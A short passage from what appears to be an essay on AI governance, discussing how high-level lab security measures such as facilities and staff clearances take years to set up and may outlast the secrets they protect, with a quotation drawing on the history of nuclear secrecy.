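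Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the buildings and staff clearances for level 5 can take years to arrange, which is longer than most of these insights would stay secret. A lab would therefore have to prepare for discoveries it has not yet made. The restrictions could also last much longer than the secrets. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who concluded from the nuclear case that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast".
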